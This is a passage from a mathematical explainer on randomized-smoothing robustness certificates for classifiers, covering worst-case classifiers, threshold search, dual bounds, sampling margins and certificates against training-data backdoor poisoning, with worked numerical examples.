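The result Cohen and colleagues prove also covers a classifier whose probability before the shift is higher than that of $h^*$. The right side is then positive or zero, so the conclusion still holds. A threshold classifier built from the lower confidence bound is therefore a safe worst case even when the base classifier's true $p$ is higher than the bound.

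### The best detector of the shift

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the same problem in 1933 for a different purpose. A statistician sees one sample from one of two known distributions and has to decide which one it came from. A false alarm means choosing the alternative distribution when the sample came from the default one, and a miss is the opposite error. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the test with the lowest miss rate for a given false alarm rate. That test chooses the alternative when the likelihood ratio is above a threshold.

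To apply the lemma, we treat a classifier as a test of whether an adversary has shifted the input. Returning $c$ means "not shifted", and returning any other class means "shifted".

| Statistical test | Smoothed classifier |
|---|---|
| Default distribution | Noise around the original input |
| Alternative distribution | Noise around the shifted input |
| False-alarm rate | $1-p$ |
| Miss rate | Share of votes for $c$ after the shift |
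| Lowest possible miss rate | Fixed-shift bound |

The worst-case classifier is thus the best detector of the shift. It returns "panda" on noisy pictures that look like copies of the original photograph and another label on those that look like copies of the altered one. If the best detector does poorly at telling from a single noisy copy whether the photograph was altered, no classifier with the same $p$ can lose many votes.

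### Pictures that share the threshold ratio

In *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt et al., 2023), the worst classifier returns $c$ on the set where $\mu_\delta(z)\le\kappa\,\mu(z)$, with $\kappa$ chosen so that this set has probability $p$ before the shift. For Gaussian noise such a $\kappa$ always exists, because no single value of the ratio $\mu_\delta(z)/\mu(z)$ has positive probability. For many other noise distributions, no $\kappa$ gives the set probability exactly $p$.

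For some noise distributions, no threshold gives a set with probability exactly $p$. Uniform noise on a square, shifted by 0.5 in both coordinates, is an example. The ratio is 0 on the 43.75% of the old square outside the new one, and 1 on the other 56.25%, where the squares overlap. The ratio is infinite on the rest of the new square, and the worst classifier never returns $c$ there, since doing so would raise the probability of $c$ after the shift without raising it before. The set has probability 0.4375 with a threshold below 1 and probability 1 with a threshold of 1, so no threshold gives a $p$ of 0.95.

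The remedy is a random decision at the threshold. The classifier returns $c$ on all pictures with a ratio below $\kappa$, on no picture with a ratio above it, and on pictures with a ratio of exactly $\kappa$ with probability

$$q=\frac{p-\Pr[\text{ratio}<\kappa]}{\Pr[\text{ratio}=\kappa]}$$

where both probabilities are those before the shift. In the square, $q$ is $(0.95-0.4375)/0.5625$, or about 0.91. A deterministic classifier could achieve the same result by returning $c$ on 91% of the area of the overlap. With discrete noise, however, each picture has a positive probability that one cannot cut into smaller pieces, so an exact match may require a coin toss. Scholten and colleagues credit the discrete version of the lemma to a 1950 paper by Tocher.

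For large inputs, the coin toss makes the worst case only slightly too pessimistic for real networks, which usually give the same answer every time they see the same picture. A deterministic classifier can use the noise in pixels that the adversary did not change as its source of randomness, and with hundreds of such pixels it can come extremely close to any $q$.

### The greedy algorithm, by hand

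When the noisy pictures fall into regions of constant ratio, finding the worst classifier takes only sorting and adding. Lee and colleagues prove that one can average a classifier's answers within each region without changing its probability of returning $c$, either before or after the shift. This reduces the choice of a classifier to the choice of one number per region. Their algorithm has three steps. (They define the ratio the other way up, so their sorting order runs from high to low.)

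1. Compute each region's probability before and after the shift, and sort the regions by ratio, lowest first.
2. Go down the list, adding up the probabilities before the shift until they reach $p$. Take only the fraction of the last region that is needed.
3. Add up the probabilities after the shift of everything taken, with the same fraction of the last region.

The fixed-shift bound is $B+\kappa(p-A)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the total probabilities, before and after the shift, of the regions preceding the threshold region.

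Suppose the images are black and white, $p$ is 0.9, and the noise independently keeps each pixel with probability 0.8 and flips it with probability 0.2. If the adversary changes one pixel, the ratio depends only on that pixel, because the noise on the others is the same before and after the shift and their probabilities cancel. The changed pixel has its original value in the noisy copy with probability 0.8 before the shift, when the noise must keep it, and 0.2 after, when the noise must flip it, so the ratio for that value is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. For the new value, the probabilities are swapped and the ratio is 4.

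The worst classifier returns the winning class on every noisy copy that shows the original value. These copies supply 0.8 of the required 0.9 probability, but only 0.2 after the shift. The remaining 0.1 must come from copies that show the new value, which are 4 times as likely after the shift. The bound is therefore $0.2+0.1\times4=0.6$. Since this is above one half, changing any one pixel cannot change the vote.

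With two changed pixels there are three regions.

| Changed pixels | Values in the noisy copy | Before | After | Ratio | Taken, before | Taken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | New | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Both original | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1/16 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 2 | One of each | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | Both new | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

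The bound for two changes is $0.04+0.26=0.30$, so the vote can flip, and the certified radius is one pixel.

Running the calculation backwards gives the $p$ that each radius requires. We fill the regions until the sum after the shift reaches one half, and the sum before the shift is then the threshold for $p$. For one change, the region with ratio 1/4 contributes 0.8 before the shift and 0.2 after it. The remaining 0.3 comes from the region with ratio 4, which adds $0.3/4=0.075$ before the shift, so $p$ must exceed $0.8+0.075=0.875$. For two changes, the regions with ratios 1/16 and 1 together contribute 0.96 before the shift and 0.36 after it. The remaining 0.14 comes from the region with ratio 16, which adds $0.14/16=0.00875$ before the shift, so $p$ must exceed $0.96+0.00875=0.96875$.

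These thresholds apply to a real experiment, in which Lee and colleagues smoothed a network for handwritten digits with the same noise after trying seven values for the probability of keeping a pixel. The table continues the calculation to four changes. It also gives the certified accuracy that Lee and colleagues measured, and the smallest number of noisy copies that can establish the required $p$ at $\alpha=0.001$ if every copy gets the same answer.

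| Changed pixels | $p$ must exceed | Unanimous copies needed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 | 52 | 92.1% |
| 2 | 0.96875 | 218 | 77.4% |
| 3 | 0.9922 | 881 | 53.9% |
| 4 | 0.9928 | 950 | 52.4% |

Certified accuracy falls steeply from two changes to three but hardly at all from three to four, because almost every image that passes the 0.9922 threshold also passes the 0.9928 threshold.

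When pixels take only two values, changing $r$ of them produces only $r+1$ regions of constant ratio. Images with 256 brightness levels produce far more, and the hard part is then counting the pictures in each region. Continuous noise may have no such regions, and then one needs a formula or a numerical search to find $\kappa$.

The algorithm also works with thresholds other than one half. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* applies the same bound to a filter that flags an input as unsafe when the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds a much smaller threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and half of the noisy copies are classified as "unsafe". With the pixel noise of the example, the share after one change is at least $0.5\times\tfrac14=0.125$, so the flag stays. Two changes can reduce the share to 0.03, which removes the flag.

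### How an error in $p$ carries over

The bound rises with $p$ because a larger quota only adds pictures. Its slope is $\kappa$. In the one-pixel example, the slope is 1/4 for $p$ below 0.8 and 4 above it. If 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the answer $c$, the observed fraction is 0.90 but the lower confidence bound on $p$ is about 0.89, which lowers the fixed-shift bound from 0.60 to 0.56. For two changed pixels and $p$ above 0.96, the slope is 16, so underestimating $p$ by 0.01 lowers the bound by 0.16. Large radii depend on this steep part of the curve, so certifying them takes many samples.

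Lee and colleagues show that under uniform noise the bound stays at zero until $p$ exceeds the share of the original picture's noisy copies that never occur after the shift. Up to that point, a classifier can reach $p$ by returning the predicted class only on those copies.

### Tight for all classifiers, loose for most

The bound is tight because the threshold classifier meets the only condition imposed, a probability of $p$ before the shift, and its probability after the shift equals the bound.

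A trained network with the same $p$ usually keeps more votes than the worst case. As Zargarbashi and colleagues note, the bound depends on the network only through $p$, so it is no higher for a network that differs from the worst case. The threshold classifier is also built for one particular shift. In the one-pixel example, it returns $c$ whenever one particular pixel shows its original value, and on half of the remaining copies. Changing that pixel reduces the share of votes for $c$ from 0.9 to 0.6, but changing any other pixel leaves it at 0.9. A network that recognises digits from many pixels is unlikely to depend so heavily on one.

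Lee and colleagues measured the gap between the general bound and the true worst case for decision trees that predict a property of molecules from 1,024 yes-or-no features. Each feature records whether a molecule contains a certain chemical substructure. Each tree could use a feature only once, so they could find the most damaging change exactly. Averaged over the training molecules, the exact worst-case probability differed from the general bound by 0.358 after one change and by 0.402 after two. These gaps are large for probabilities, and they are consistent with the exhaustive search on handwritten digits, where changing two pixels did much less damage than the certificate allowed for.

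The certified radius is exact for some classifiers. With Gaussian noise, the threshold classifier has a flat boundary, as a linear classifier does. Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing a two-class linear classifier leaves its answers unchanged and that the certified radius equals the distance to its boundary.

### The trade-off function of differential privacy

Differential privacy faces the same detection problem. A spy sees one randomized result and tries to tell which of two databases produced it. The trade-off function $T(a)$ gives the lowest miss rate that any test can achieve with a false-alarm rate of $a$. The spy's two databases correspond to the original and the shifted input, so the fixed-shift bound is

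$$T(1-p)$$

If the result reveals nothing, $T(a)=1-a$, and the bound is $p$ itself. The more the result reveals, the lower $T$ falls.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) derives a certificate from this link. It assumes a trade-off function $T$ that holds for every shift up to size $r$, a lower bound $p_A$ on the winning class's share, and an upper bound $p_B$ on the share of every other class. The answer cannot change under these shifts if $T(1-p_A)\ge 1-T(p_B)$. The left side is the winner's lowest possible share after the shift, and the right side is the highest share any rival can reach. For Gaussian noise, solving for the largest $r$ gives the same radius as the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

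The older definition of differential privacy says that the probability of any outcome on one database is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times its probability on the other, plus $\delta$. (This $\delta$ is a probability, unrelated to the shift.) Every such guarantee yields a lower bound on the votes, but a single one may be weak. In the example with two changed pixels and $p=0.9$, the noise satisfies the definition with $e^\varepsilon=16$ and $\delta=0$, which guarantees only that $c$ keeps at least $0.9/16=0.056$ of the votes. The same noise also satisfies it with $e^\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.6$, which gives the exact bound, $0.9-0.6=0.30$.

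Plotted against the false-alarm rate, each guarantee is a straight line that lies on or below the trade-off function, and the highest line at each point gives the function itself. For one changed pixel, two lines are enough:

$$T(a)=\max\Big(1-4a,\ \frac{1-a}{4}\Big)$$

At $a=0.1$ this is 0.6, the same value the greedy algorithm gives. The complete list of guarantees, with the smallest possible $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, is the privacy profile. It contains the same information as the trade-off function, and optimizing over its lines is the dual form of the search for $\kappa$. Lecuyer and colleagues' early radii were loose because they relied on individual guarantees. The privacy profile is computed from a measure of distance between distributions called the hockey-stick divergence. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) credits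 Dvijotham and colleagues with showing in 2020 that this divergence can recover the optimal certificates in general.

### Combining noise in training with noise at the input

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses privacy profiles against backdoor attacks, in which an adversary tampers with some of the training data and later alters the input. For example, doctored training images could teach a network to misread any picture with a small mark in the corner. The defender randomizes both the training and the input, and a certificate has to cover both of the adversary's changes together.

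The trade-off function covers this case in principle, but one still has to find the best test. When the two sources of noise are independent, the likelihood ratio of a pair of outcomes is the product of the two ratios, so the logarithms add. Finding the threshold requires the distribution of that sum, which is easy to compute when both sources are Gaussian but usually has no formula when they are of different types. Privacy researchers have worked out profiles for many randomized training methods and written software that combines them numerically. The 2026 paper uses Google's software to compute an upper limit on the combined profile, which keeps the certificate sound, and then converts the profile back into a bound on the votes.

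One case has a formula. In Deep Partition Aggregation, the defender splits the training data into $N$ groups and trains a separate model on each. An adversary who changes $R$ training examples can affect at most $R$ models. If each vote uses a randomly chosen model on a noisy copy of the input, and the input noise has trade-off function $T$, the combined function is

$$T_{\text{both}}(a)=\Big(1-\frac{R}{N}\Big)\,T\!\left(\frac{a}{1-R/N}\right)$$

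for $a$ up to $1-R/N$, and zero beyond that.

With 100 models, 10 changed training examples, one changed pixel and $p=0.9$, the greedy algorithm gives the same result. The 10 affected models provide 0.1 of the quota at ratio 0, because none of their original versions remain after the attack. For the other 90 models, copies that show the changed pixel's original value provide 0.72 of the quota and contribute 0.18 to the probability after the attack. The remaining 0.08 of the quota comes at ratio 4 and contributes 0.32. The total is exactly 0.5, so the certificate narrowly fails. With nine changed examples, the total is 0.51 and the prediction is safe.

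The paper also covers DP-SGD, a training method that limits each example's influence on every update and adds Gaussian noise. If the adversary may add or remove up to $R$ examples, the paper computes a separate bound for each combination of additions and removals and takes the lowest. This gives a higher bound than using a single profile for all the combinations. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the method certified more predictions against tampering with the training data than earlier calculations based on Rényi divergence. Most of the computation moves to the probability stage, because DP-SGD training is random and estimating $p$ requires training many models as well as running them on noisy inputs.

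## How is the threshold found when there is no formula?

Sorting regions by their likelihood ratio works when the noisy copies fall into a modest number of regions. Under continuous noise the ratio usually changes smoothly, so there is no finite list of regions to sort, and one has to search for the threshold $\kappa$ numerically. Let $A(\kappa)$ be the probability, before the shift, that a noisy copy has a ratio of at most $\kappa$, and let $B(\kappa)$ be the same probability after the shift. The worst-case classifier uses the $\kappa$ at which $A(\kappa)=p$, and the fixed-shift bound is $B(\kappa)$.

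Raising $\kappa$ only adds points to the set, so $A$ never falls and binary search works, as it did for the radius. Each step keeps the upper half of the interval if $A$ is below $p$ at the midpoint and the lower half otherwise. Because ratios can span many orders of magnitude, it is better to search over $\ln\kappa$. Thirty halvings shrink an interval of length 20 to about $2\times10^{-8}$. If $A$ jumps past $p$ because many points share one ratio, the search converges to the jump, and a random decision at the threshold makes $A$ equal to $p$.

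The search stops with a small interval, and the lower end is the safe one to use. $A$ is at most $p$ there, so $B$ cannot exceed the true bound. Using the upper end can overstate the remaining votes.

The difficulty is computing $A$ and $B$, which are integrals over all possible noisy copies. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a grid with just two points per number would have about $10^{925}$ points.

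### Two numbers instead of thousands

Symmetry removes almost all of these dimensions when the density of the noise depends only on its Euclidean length. Write the density as $m(\|z\|)$, where $z$ is the noise, and let $s$ be its length, $r$ the length of the shift, and $u$ the cosine of the angle between them. By the law of cosines, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{m\big(\sqrt{s^2+r^2-2sru}\big)}{m(s)}$$

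It depends on only two numbers, the length $s$ and the component of the noise along the shift, $su$.

All directions of the noise are equally likely. Directions whose cosine is near $u$ form a band around the sphere, and the density of $u$ is proportional to the band's size, which is proportional to $(1-u^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. So $(1+u)/2$ has a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to $(d-1)/2$. Standard software can quickly evaluate its distribution function, $F_d$. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so $u$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and $F_3(b)=b$.

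Now fix the length $s$, and suppose that the density falls with distance. The ratio is at most $\kappa$ exactly when the noisy copy lies at least a distance $\rho$ from the shifted input, where $m(\rho)=\kappa\,m(s)$. Solving this condition for $u$ gives the probability for that length, and averaging over lengths gives

$$A(\kappa)=\mathbb{E}_s\left[F_d\!\left(\frac{(s+r)^2-\rho^2}{4sr}\right)\right]$$

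The length $s$ has a density proportional to $s^{d-1}m(s)$, so only a one-dimensional integral remains. For $B$, the same steps with $m(\rho')=m(s)/\kappa$ give

$$B(\kappa)=1-\mathbb{E}_s\left[F_d\!\left(\frac{(s+r)^2-\rho'^2}{4sr}\right)\right]$$

If the required density is above the peak, no distance has that density, so $\rho$ or $\rho'$ is zero. Yang and colleagues state both integrals, but their $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the one used here.

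Gaussian noise provides a check. Its density is proportional to $e^{-s^2/2\sigma^2}$, so $\rho^2=s^2-2\sigma^2\ln\kappa$. The condition on $u$ becomes

$$su\ \le\ \frac r2+\frac{\sigma^2\ln\kappa}{r}$$

The right side no longer depends on the length, and $su$ is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$. Hence $A=\Phi\big(\tfrac{r}{2\sigma}+\tfrac{\sigma\ln\kappa}{r}\big)$, and $B$ is the same expression with a minus sign before $\tfrac{r}{2\sigma}$. Setting $B$ to one half gives $\ln\kappa=r^2/2\sigma^2$ and $A=\Phi(r/\sigma)$, which is the formula of Cohen and colleagues solved for the probability instead of the radius.

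The integral gives the same number. For $d=3$ and $\sigma=r=1$, the threshold is $\kappa=e^{1/2}$ and the condition is $u\le 1/s$. Lengths below 1 always satisfy it and have probability 0.199. A longer length $s$ satisfies it with probability $(1+1/s)/2$, and integrating this over the distribution of lengths above 1 contributes 0.643. The unrounded terms add to 0.841, which equals $\Phi(1)$.

Large inputs cause two numerical problems. With $\sigma=0.5$, the length of the noise on a CIFAR-10 image is almost always between 26.5 and 29, so an integration routine that starts from zero can miss the peak. The factor $s^{d-1}$ is also about $10^{4430}$, which is too large for an ordinary floating-point number. Both problems can be avoided by working with logarithms and integrating over the known distribution of the length. For Gaussian noise, $s^2/2\sigma^2$ has a Gamma distribution with parameter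 $d/2$.

Finding $\rho$ means inverting the density, which takes one line for Gaussian noise. Some other noise distributions multiply the Gaussian density by a negative power of the length. For these, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the Lambert W function, which inverts $we^w$ and is available in standard software.

### The level set method and its table

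Yang and colleagues derive these integrals with what they call the level set method. A level set is a set of points with equal density, like a contour line on a map. On each contour where the original noise has density $t$, the worst-case classifier assigns the other classes the part where the shifted density exceeds $\kappa t$. That part lies inside a contour of the shifted noise. Adding up these parts over all $t$, each weighted by the thickness of its layer, gives $1-A(\kappa)$.

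This works for any noise with a smooth enough density, but it is practical only if one can measure how much of one contour lies inside another. The Beta function above gives this amount for spheres. Cubes are also manageable, but most other shapes have no simple expression.

Yang and colleagues run the calculation backwards, as in the example with black-and-white pixels, so that $p$ is an output. Their Algorithm 1 goes through a list of radii in advance. For each radius $r$ it does the following, stated here in terms of the winning class:

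1. Take a shift of length $r$ along one axis. Any direction will do, since the noise is the same in all of them.
2. Find by binary search the $\kappa$ at which $B(\kappa)$ is one half.
3. Compute $A(\kappa)$ and store it as the $p$ that this radius requires.

Algorithm 2 then certifies an input by looking up the largest radius whose required $p$ the input reaches.

For noise with density proportional to $e^{-\|z\|}$ in three dimensions, the integrals can be done by hand. A shift of length 1 changes the distance to the centre by at most 1, so $\ln\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1. The search evaluates $\ln\kappa$ at 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, where the winning class keeps 37.9%, 65.7%, 51.0% and 44.3% of the votes. It converges to $\ln\kappa=0.232$, where $A$ is 0.729. Repeating the search for four radii gives a small table.

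| Radius | $\kappa$ | $p$ must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 4.70 | 0.947 |

An input with a lower confidence bound of 0.80 gets radius 1. Its exact radius is 1.41, so a finer table would certify a larger radius. Linear interpolation between the rows is not safe, because the radius rises faster as $p$ approaches 1. At $p=0.80$, a straight line between the second and third rows gives 1.49, which is too large.

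The same table works for every input and every network, and for every noise level after rescaling. Doubling the width of the noise doubles every radius and leaves the required probabilities unchanged, so one table is enough for each noise shape and input size.

Yang and colleagues do not specify which end of the final search interval to store. For a table, the upper end is the safe one because it overstates the required $p$. When the search starts from a known $p$, the lower end is safe instead.

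### A bound that holds for any multiplier

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, derive a bound that needs no exact threshold. Choose any number $\lambda\ge0$, called the multiplier. Every classifier $h$ that returns $c$ with probability at least $p$ before the shift satisfies

$$P_\delta(h)\ \ge\ \lambda p-D(\lambda),\qquad D(\lambda)=\int\big(\lambda\,\mu(z)-\mu_\delta(z)\big)_+\,dz$$

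where $\mu$ and $\mu_\delta$ are the densities before and after the shift, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

The proof takes two steps. Adding and subtracting $\lambda P(h)$ gives

$$P_\delta(h)=\lambda P(h)-\int h(z)\big(\lambda\,\mu(z)-\mu_\delta(z)\big)\,dz$$

The first term is at least $\lambda p$. Since $h(z)$ lies between 0 and 1, the integral is largest, with value $D(\lambda)$, when $h$ is 1 wherever the bracket is positive and 0 elsewhere. This argument doesn't depend on choosing the right $\lambda$.

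The threshold $\kappa$ is the $\lambda$ that maximizes $\lambda p-D(\lambda)$, because the slope $p-A(\lambda)$ is zero when $A(\lambda)=p$. At that $\lambda$, the bound equals the exact fixed-shift bound, a property called strong duality. Each $\lambda$ corresponds to one of the straight lines that make up the trade-off function of differential privacy. Zhang and colleagues check that the maximum over $\lambda$ reproduces the Gaussian formula.

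The next table uses Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.5$, a shift of length 1 and $p=0.99$. The last column gives $B(\lambda)$, the value one would report after stopping the search for $\kappa$ at $\lambda$ and using $\lambda$ without correction.

| $\lambda$ | $\lambda p-D(\lambda)$ | $B(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.423 |
| 10 | 0.617 | 0.560 |
| 14.2 (exact) | 0.628 | 0.628 |
| 20 | 0.616 | 0.691 |
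| 30 | 0.562 | 0.758 |

The dual bound never exceeds the true 0.628, and because the curve is flat near its peak, a rough $\lambda$ lowers the bound only slightly. Even $\lambda = 5$ or $\lambda = 30$ is enough to certify this shift. The uncorrected figure is too high for every $\lambda$ above 14.2.

The same inequality makes lookup tables safe. For any positive $\lambda$, a shift cannot change the vote if $p$ exceeds $(\tfrac12+D(\lambda))/\lambda$. For this noise and shift, the exact threshold is 0.9772, reached at $\lambda=7.39$. Using $\lambda=5$ gives 0.9799 and $\lambda=10$ gives 0.9783, which are slightly stricter than necessary but cannot produce a false certificate.

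### Estimating the integral by sampling

Some noises have neither spherical nor cubical contours. For protection against ℓ∞ shifts, Zhang and colleagues propose a density that multiplies a Gaussian by a negative power of the largest coordinate, and the reduction to one dimension fails for it. They estimate $D(\lambda)$ by Monte Carlo sampling, which means averaging over random draws. The integral is the average, over noise before the shift, of

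$$\left(\lambda-\frac{\mu_\delta(z)}{\mu(z)}\right)_+$$

One draws $n$ noise vectors, computes this quantity for each and takes the mean. The calculation needs only these samples and the ratio of two densities, in which any unknown constant cancels. It does not involve the network.

Each value lies between 0 and $\lambda$. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the mean of bounded independent values can stray from its expectation, then gives a margin of

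$$\lambda\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2n}}$$

that the error exceeds with probability at most $\beta$. One subtracts the margin from the bound. With 100,000 samples and $\beta=0.001$, the square root is 0.0062. In the example with $p=0.99$, where $\lambda$ is 14.2, the margin is 0.087 and lowers the bound from 0.628 to about 0.540.

Because the margin is proportional to $\lambda$, subtracting it has the same effect as lowering $p$ by 0.0062. This reduces the largest radii most, because $p$ is close to 1 there. For Gaussian noise, a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies would certify about 2.50σ instead of 3.81σ. Estimating the threshold from a hundred million noise samples would raise the certified radius to 3.47σ, and ten billion would raise it to 3.75σ.

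Drawing the noise around the shifted input avoids most of this loss. A rearrangement of the same integral gives

$$\lambda p-D(\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu_\delta}\left[\min\!\left(1,\ \lambda\,\frac{\mu(z)}{\mu_\delta(z)}\right)\right]-\lambda(1-p)$$

The averaged values now lie between 0 and 1, so the margin is 0.0062 for every $\lambda$. The bound in the example falls only to 0.622, and the unanimous vote certifies a radius of 3.80σ.

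### Tuning the multiplier on the same samples

Trying many values of $\lambda$ and keeping the best result is like choosing a class after seeing the votes, which can make a confidence bound fail. Whether the bound fails here depends on which estimate one repeats.

Zhang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 goes through a grid of values. For each $\lambda$ it draws new noisy copies, runs the network on them, and computes a new lower bound on $p$ and a new estimate of $D(\lambda)$. It certifies the input if the best result reaches one half. Repeating the estimate of $p$ is wasteful and risky. If each lower bound fails with probability 0.001, the probability that at least one of 100 independent bounds fails is about 9.5%, and taking the maximum tends to select the bounds that are too high. Estimating $p$ only once avoids both problems.

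Their Algorithm 2, which they recommend in practice, chooses $\lambda$ from small samples, then computes the bound from large new ones. Because the final samples are new, the choice of $\lambda$ needs no correction, just as CERTIFY needs none for its guess of the class. The failure probabilities of the two final estimates still add up.

For $D(\lambda)$ alone, even the second sample is unnecessary. Hong, Wang and Hong (2022), in *UniCR*, use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which covers the whole distribution of a sampled quantity at once. Let $G(t)$ be the true probability that the likelihood ratio is at most $t$, and let $G_n(t)$ be the share of $n$ samples for which it is. The probability that the two differ by more than $\Delta$ at any $t$ is at most $2e^{-2n\Delta^2}$. For every ratio $R$,

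$$(\lambda-R)_+=\int_0^\lambda \mathbf 1[R\le t]\,dt$$

so the error in the estimate of $D(\lambda)$ is at most $\lambda\Delta$, for all $\lambda$ simultaneously. Setting $2e^{-2n\Delta^2}=\beta$ gives exactly the Hoeffding margin above. One can therefore try as many values of $\lambda$ as one likes on one set of noise samples without any correction. The same holds for the rearranged version.

In one theorem, Zhang and colleagues state a two-sided inequality but omit the 2 inside the logarithm. The statement is slightly wrong, but the certificate is still valid, because only an underestimate of $D(\lambda)$ could invalidate it, and the one-sided inequality that guards against this does not need the 2.

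Hong and colleagues use the inequality for a different purpose. They compute the ratio for a sample of noise vectors and set $\kappa$ to the value below which a share $p$ of the ratios falls. This works for any continuous noise, and they combine it with a numerical search over directions of the shift. However, they do not subtract $\Delta$, so the radius may be too large or too small. Their confidence calculation uses $\Delta=0.1$, which requires only about 400 samples. An error of 0.1 can turn a probability of 0.99 into 0.89, which for Gaussian noise changes the radius from 2.33σ to 1.23σ. In their plots, the radii closely match the known formulas, but they are approximations, not certificates.

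### Costs and directions of error

Numerical integration also has errors, though they are tiny. Li and colleagues set an absolute error limit of $1.5\times10^{-8}$ in their software and abstain if it reports that it cannot meet the limit. This never happened in their experiments. They widen the search interval until it contains the right multiplier despite the errors, take the end that gives the lower bound, and subtract the limit from the final integral before comparing it with one half. The software only estimates its error, so this is very good evidence but not a strict proof. For Gaussian noise, an error of this size starts to matter at a radius of about 5.5σ, which would take more than 300 million unanimous copies to certify.

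| Method | Noise it can handle | Work for each input | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Spherical or cubical contours | One lookup | Radius too small, if built from the safe end |
| Integration | Spherical or cubical contours | Several hundred one-dimensional integrals | About $10^{-8}$, which one can subtract |
| Dual form with sampling | Any noise with samples and a computable ratio | Many density ratios, no network runs | Random, covered by the margin except with probability $\beta$ |
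| Threshold read from samples | Any continuous noise | Many density ratios, no network runs | Either direction |

The integration figure is for finding the radius to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 4. That takes 12 halvings, each of which needs about 30 more to find $\kappa$. Building a table of 1,000 radii takes about 30,000 integrals once, so it saves computation after roughly 80 inputs. Even without a table, the search takes little time compared with running the network. Li and colleagues solve a harder problem, with two measured probabilities and two multipliers, in 3.2 seconds per ImageNet image, while running the network on the noisy copies takes around 200 seconds.

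Sampling can also fill a table, since $D(\lambda)$ does not depend on the input. An unlucky estimate in one row then produces a false radius for every input that uses that row. A much smaller $\beta$ reduces this risk, and lowering it from one in a thousand to one in a billion widens the margin by a factor of only 1.7.

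## Which shift of the input is the worst one?

The fixed-shift bound covers one shift, but an adversary may use any shift up to the certified radius. The worst-shift stage must therefore find the shift that can reduce the winning class's votes the most. For a CIFAR-10 image, the candidate shifts fill a ball in 3,072 dimensions, so it is impossible to try them all.

### Why missing a shift is dangerous

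For a given $p$, let $b(\delta)$ be the fixed-shift bound after the shift $\delta$. Suppose one tests only the shifts in a single direction $u$, a vector of size 1 in the chosen norm. Yang and colleagues compare the true radius, on the left, with the result of this test:

$$\sup\Big\{r:\min_{\|\delta\|\le r} b(\delta)>\tfrac12\Big\}\ \le\ \sup\big\{r:\ b(ru)>\tfrac12\big\}$$

The minimum on the left also covers shifts that the test skips. These extra shifts can only lower the minimum, so the test can overstate the radius but never understate it.

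The earlier stages have a safe side. An underestimate of $p$ shrinks the radius, and any multiplier $\lambda$ gives a valid bound. For a whole set of shifts, the dual bound of Zhang and colleagues becomes

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda p-\max_{\delta}D_\delta(\lambda)\Big\}$$

where $D_\delta(\lambda)$ is the integral $D(\lambda)$ from the previous section for the shift $\delta$. A search that misses the worst $\delta$ makes the subtracted term too small and the bound too high.

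The error can be large. For example, with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.5$, a CIFAR-10 image with $p=0.99$, and shifts measured in the ℓ∞ norm, the true radius is 5.4 of the 255 brightness levels, as a formula below shows. Testing a random direction, with each coordinate drawn from a normal distribution, typically gives a radius of about 20 levels. Even the smallest radius among a million random directions would be about 15 levels. Yet changing every number in the image by 15 levels can leave the original winning class with fewer than one vote in 10,000.

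Failing to find a worse shift doesn't prove that none exists, just as a failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. Testing a dense grid of shifts and bounding what happens between its points is infeasible, because covering the ball of shifts with balls of half its radius takes at least $2^{3072}$ of them.

Enlarging the set of shifts keeps the certificate valid, because extra candidates can never raise the minimum. According to Yang and colleagues, the divergence-based certificates of Dvijotham and colleagues do this by replacing the shifted noise distributions with all distributions within a certain distance of the original. The larger set is easier to handle but can make the radius much smaller. The alternative is to prove where the worst shift lies.

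### When one test shift is enough

If the density of the noise depends only on its Euclidean length, any two shifts of equal length have the same fixed-shift bound. Rotating space so that the first shift lands on the second does not change the distribution of the noise. If we rotate a classifier's answers in the same way, the rotated classifier therefore has the same $p$ and keeps as many votes after the second shift as the original did after the first. This holds for every classifier, so the two shifts have the same worst case.

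One still has to know that longer shifts are worse, which is not true of all noise. Suppose the input is a single number, the noise is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability, and $p$ is 0.9. After a shift of 2, the original and shifted inputs share four of their five possible noisy copies, and the bound is 0.7. After a shift of 1, they share none, and the bound is 0. Testing only shifts of size 2 would certify a radius of 2, although the true radius is zero.

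Zhang and colleagues rule this out for three families of noise and every positive $\lambda$. They multiply a Gaussian or Laplace density by a negative power of a norm, which concentrates the noise nearer the input. Laplace noise has independent coordinates with density proportional to $e^{-|z|/b}$.

| Density proportional to | Norm of the shift | Worst shift of size $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\|z\|_1^{-k}\,e^{-\|z\|_1/b}$ | ℓ1 | $(r,0,\dots,0)$ |
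| $\|z\|_2^{-k}\,e^{-\|z\|_2^2/2\sigma^2}$ | ℓ2 | $(r,0,\dots,0)$ |
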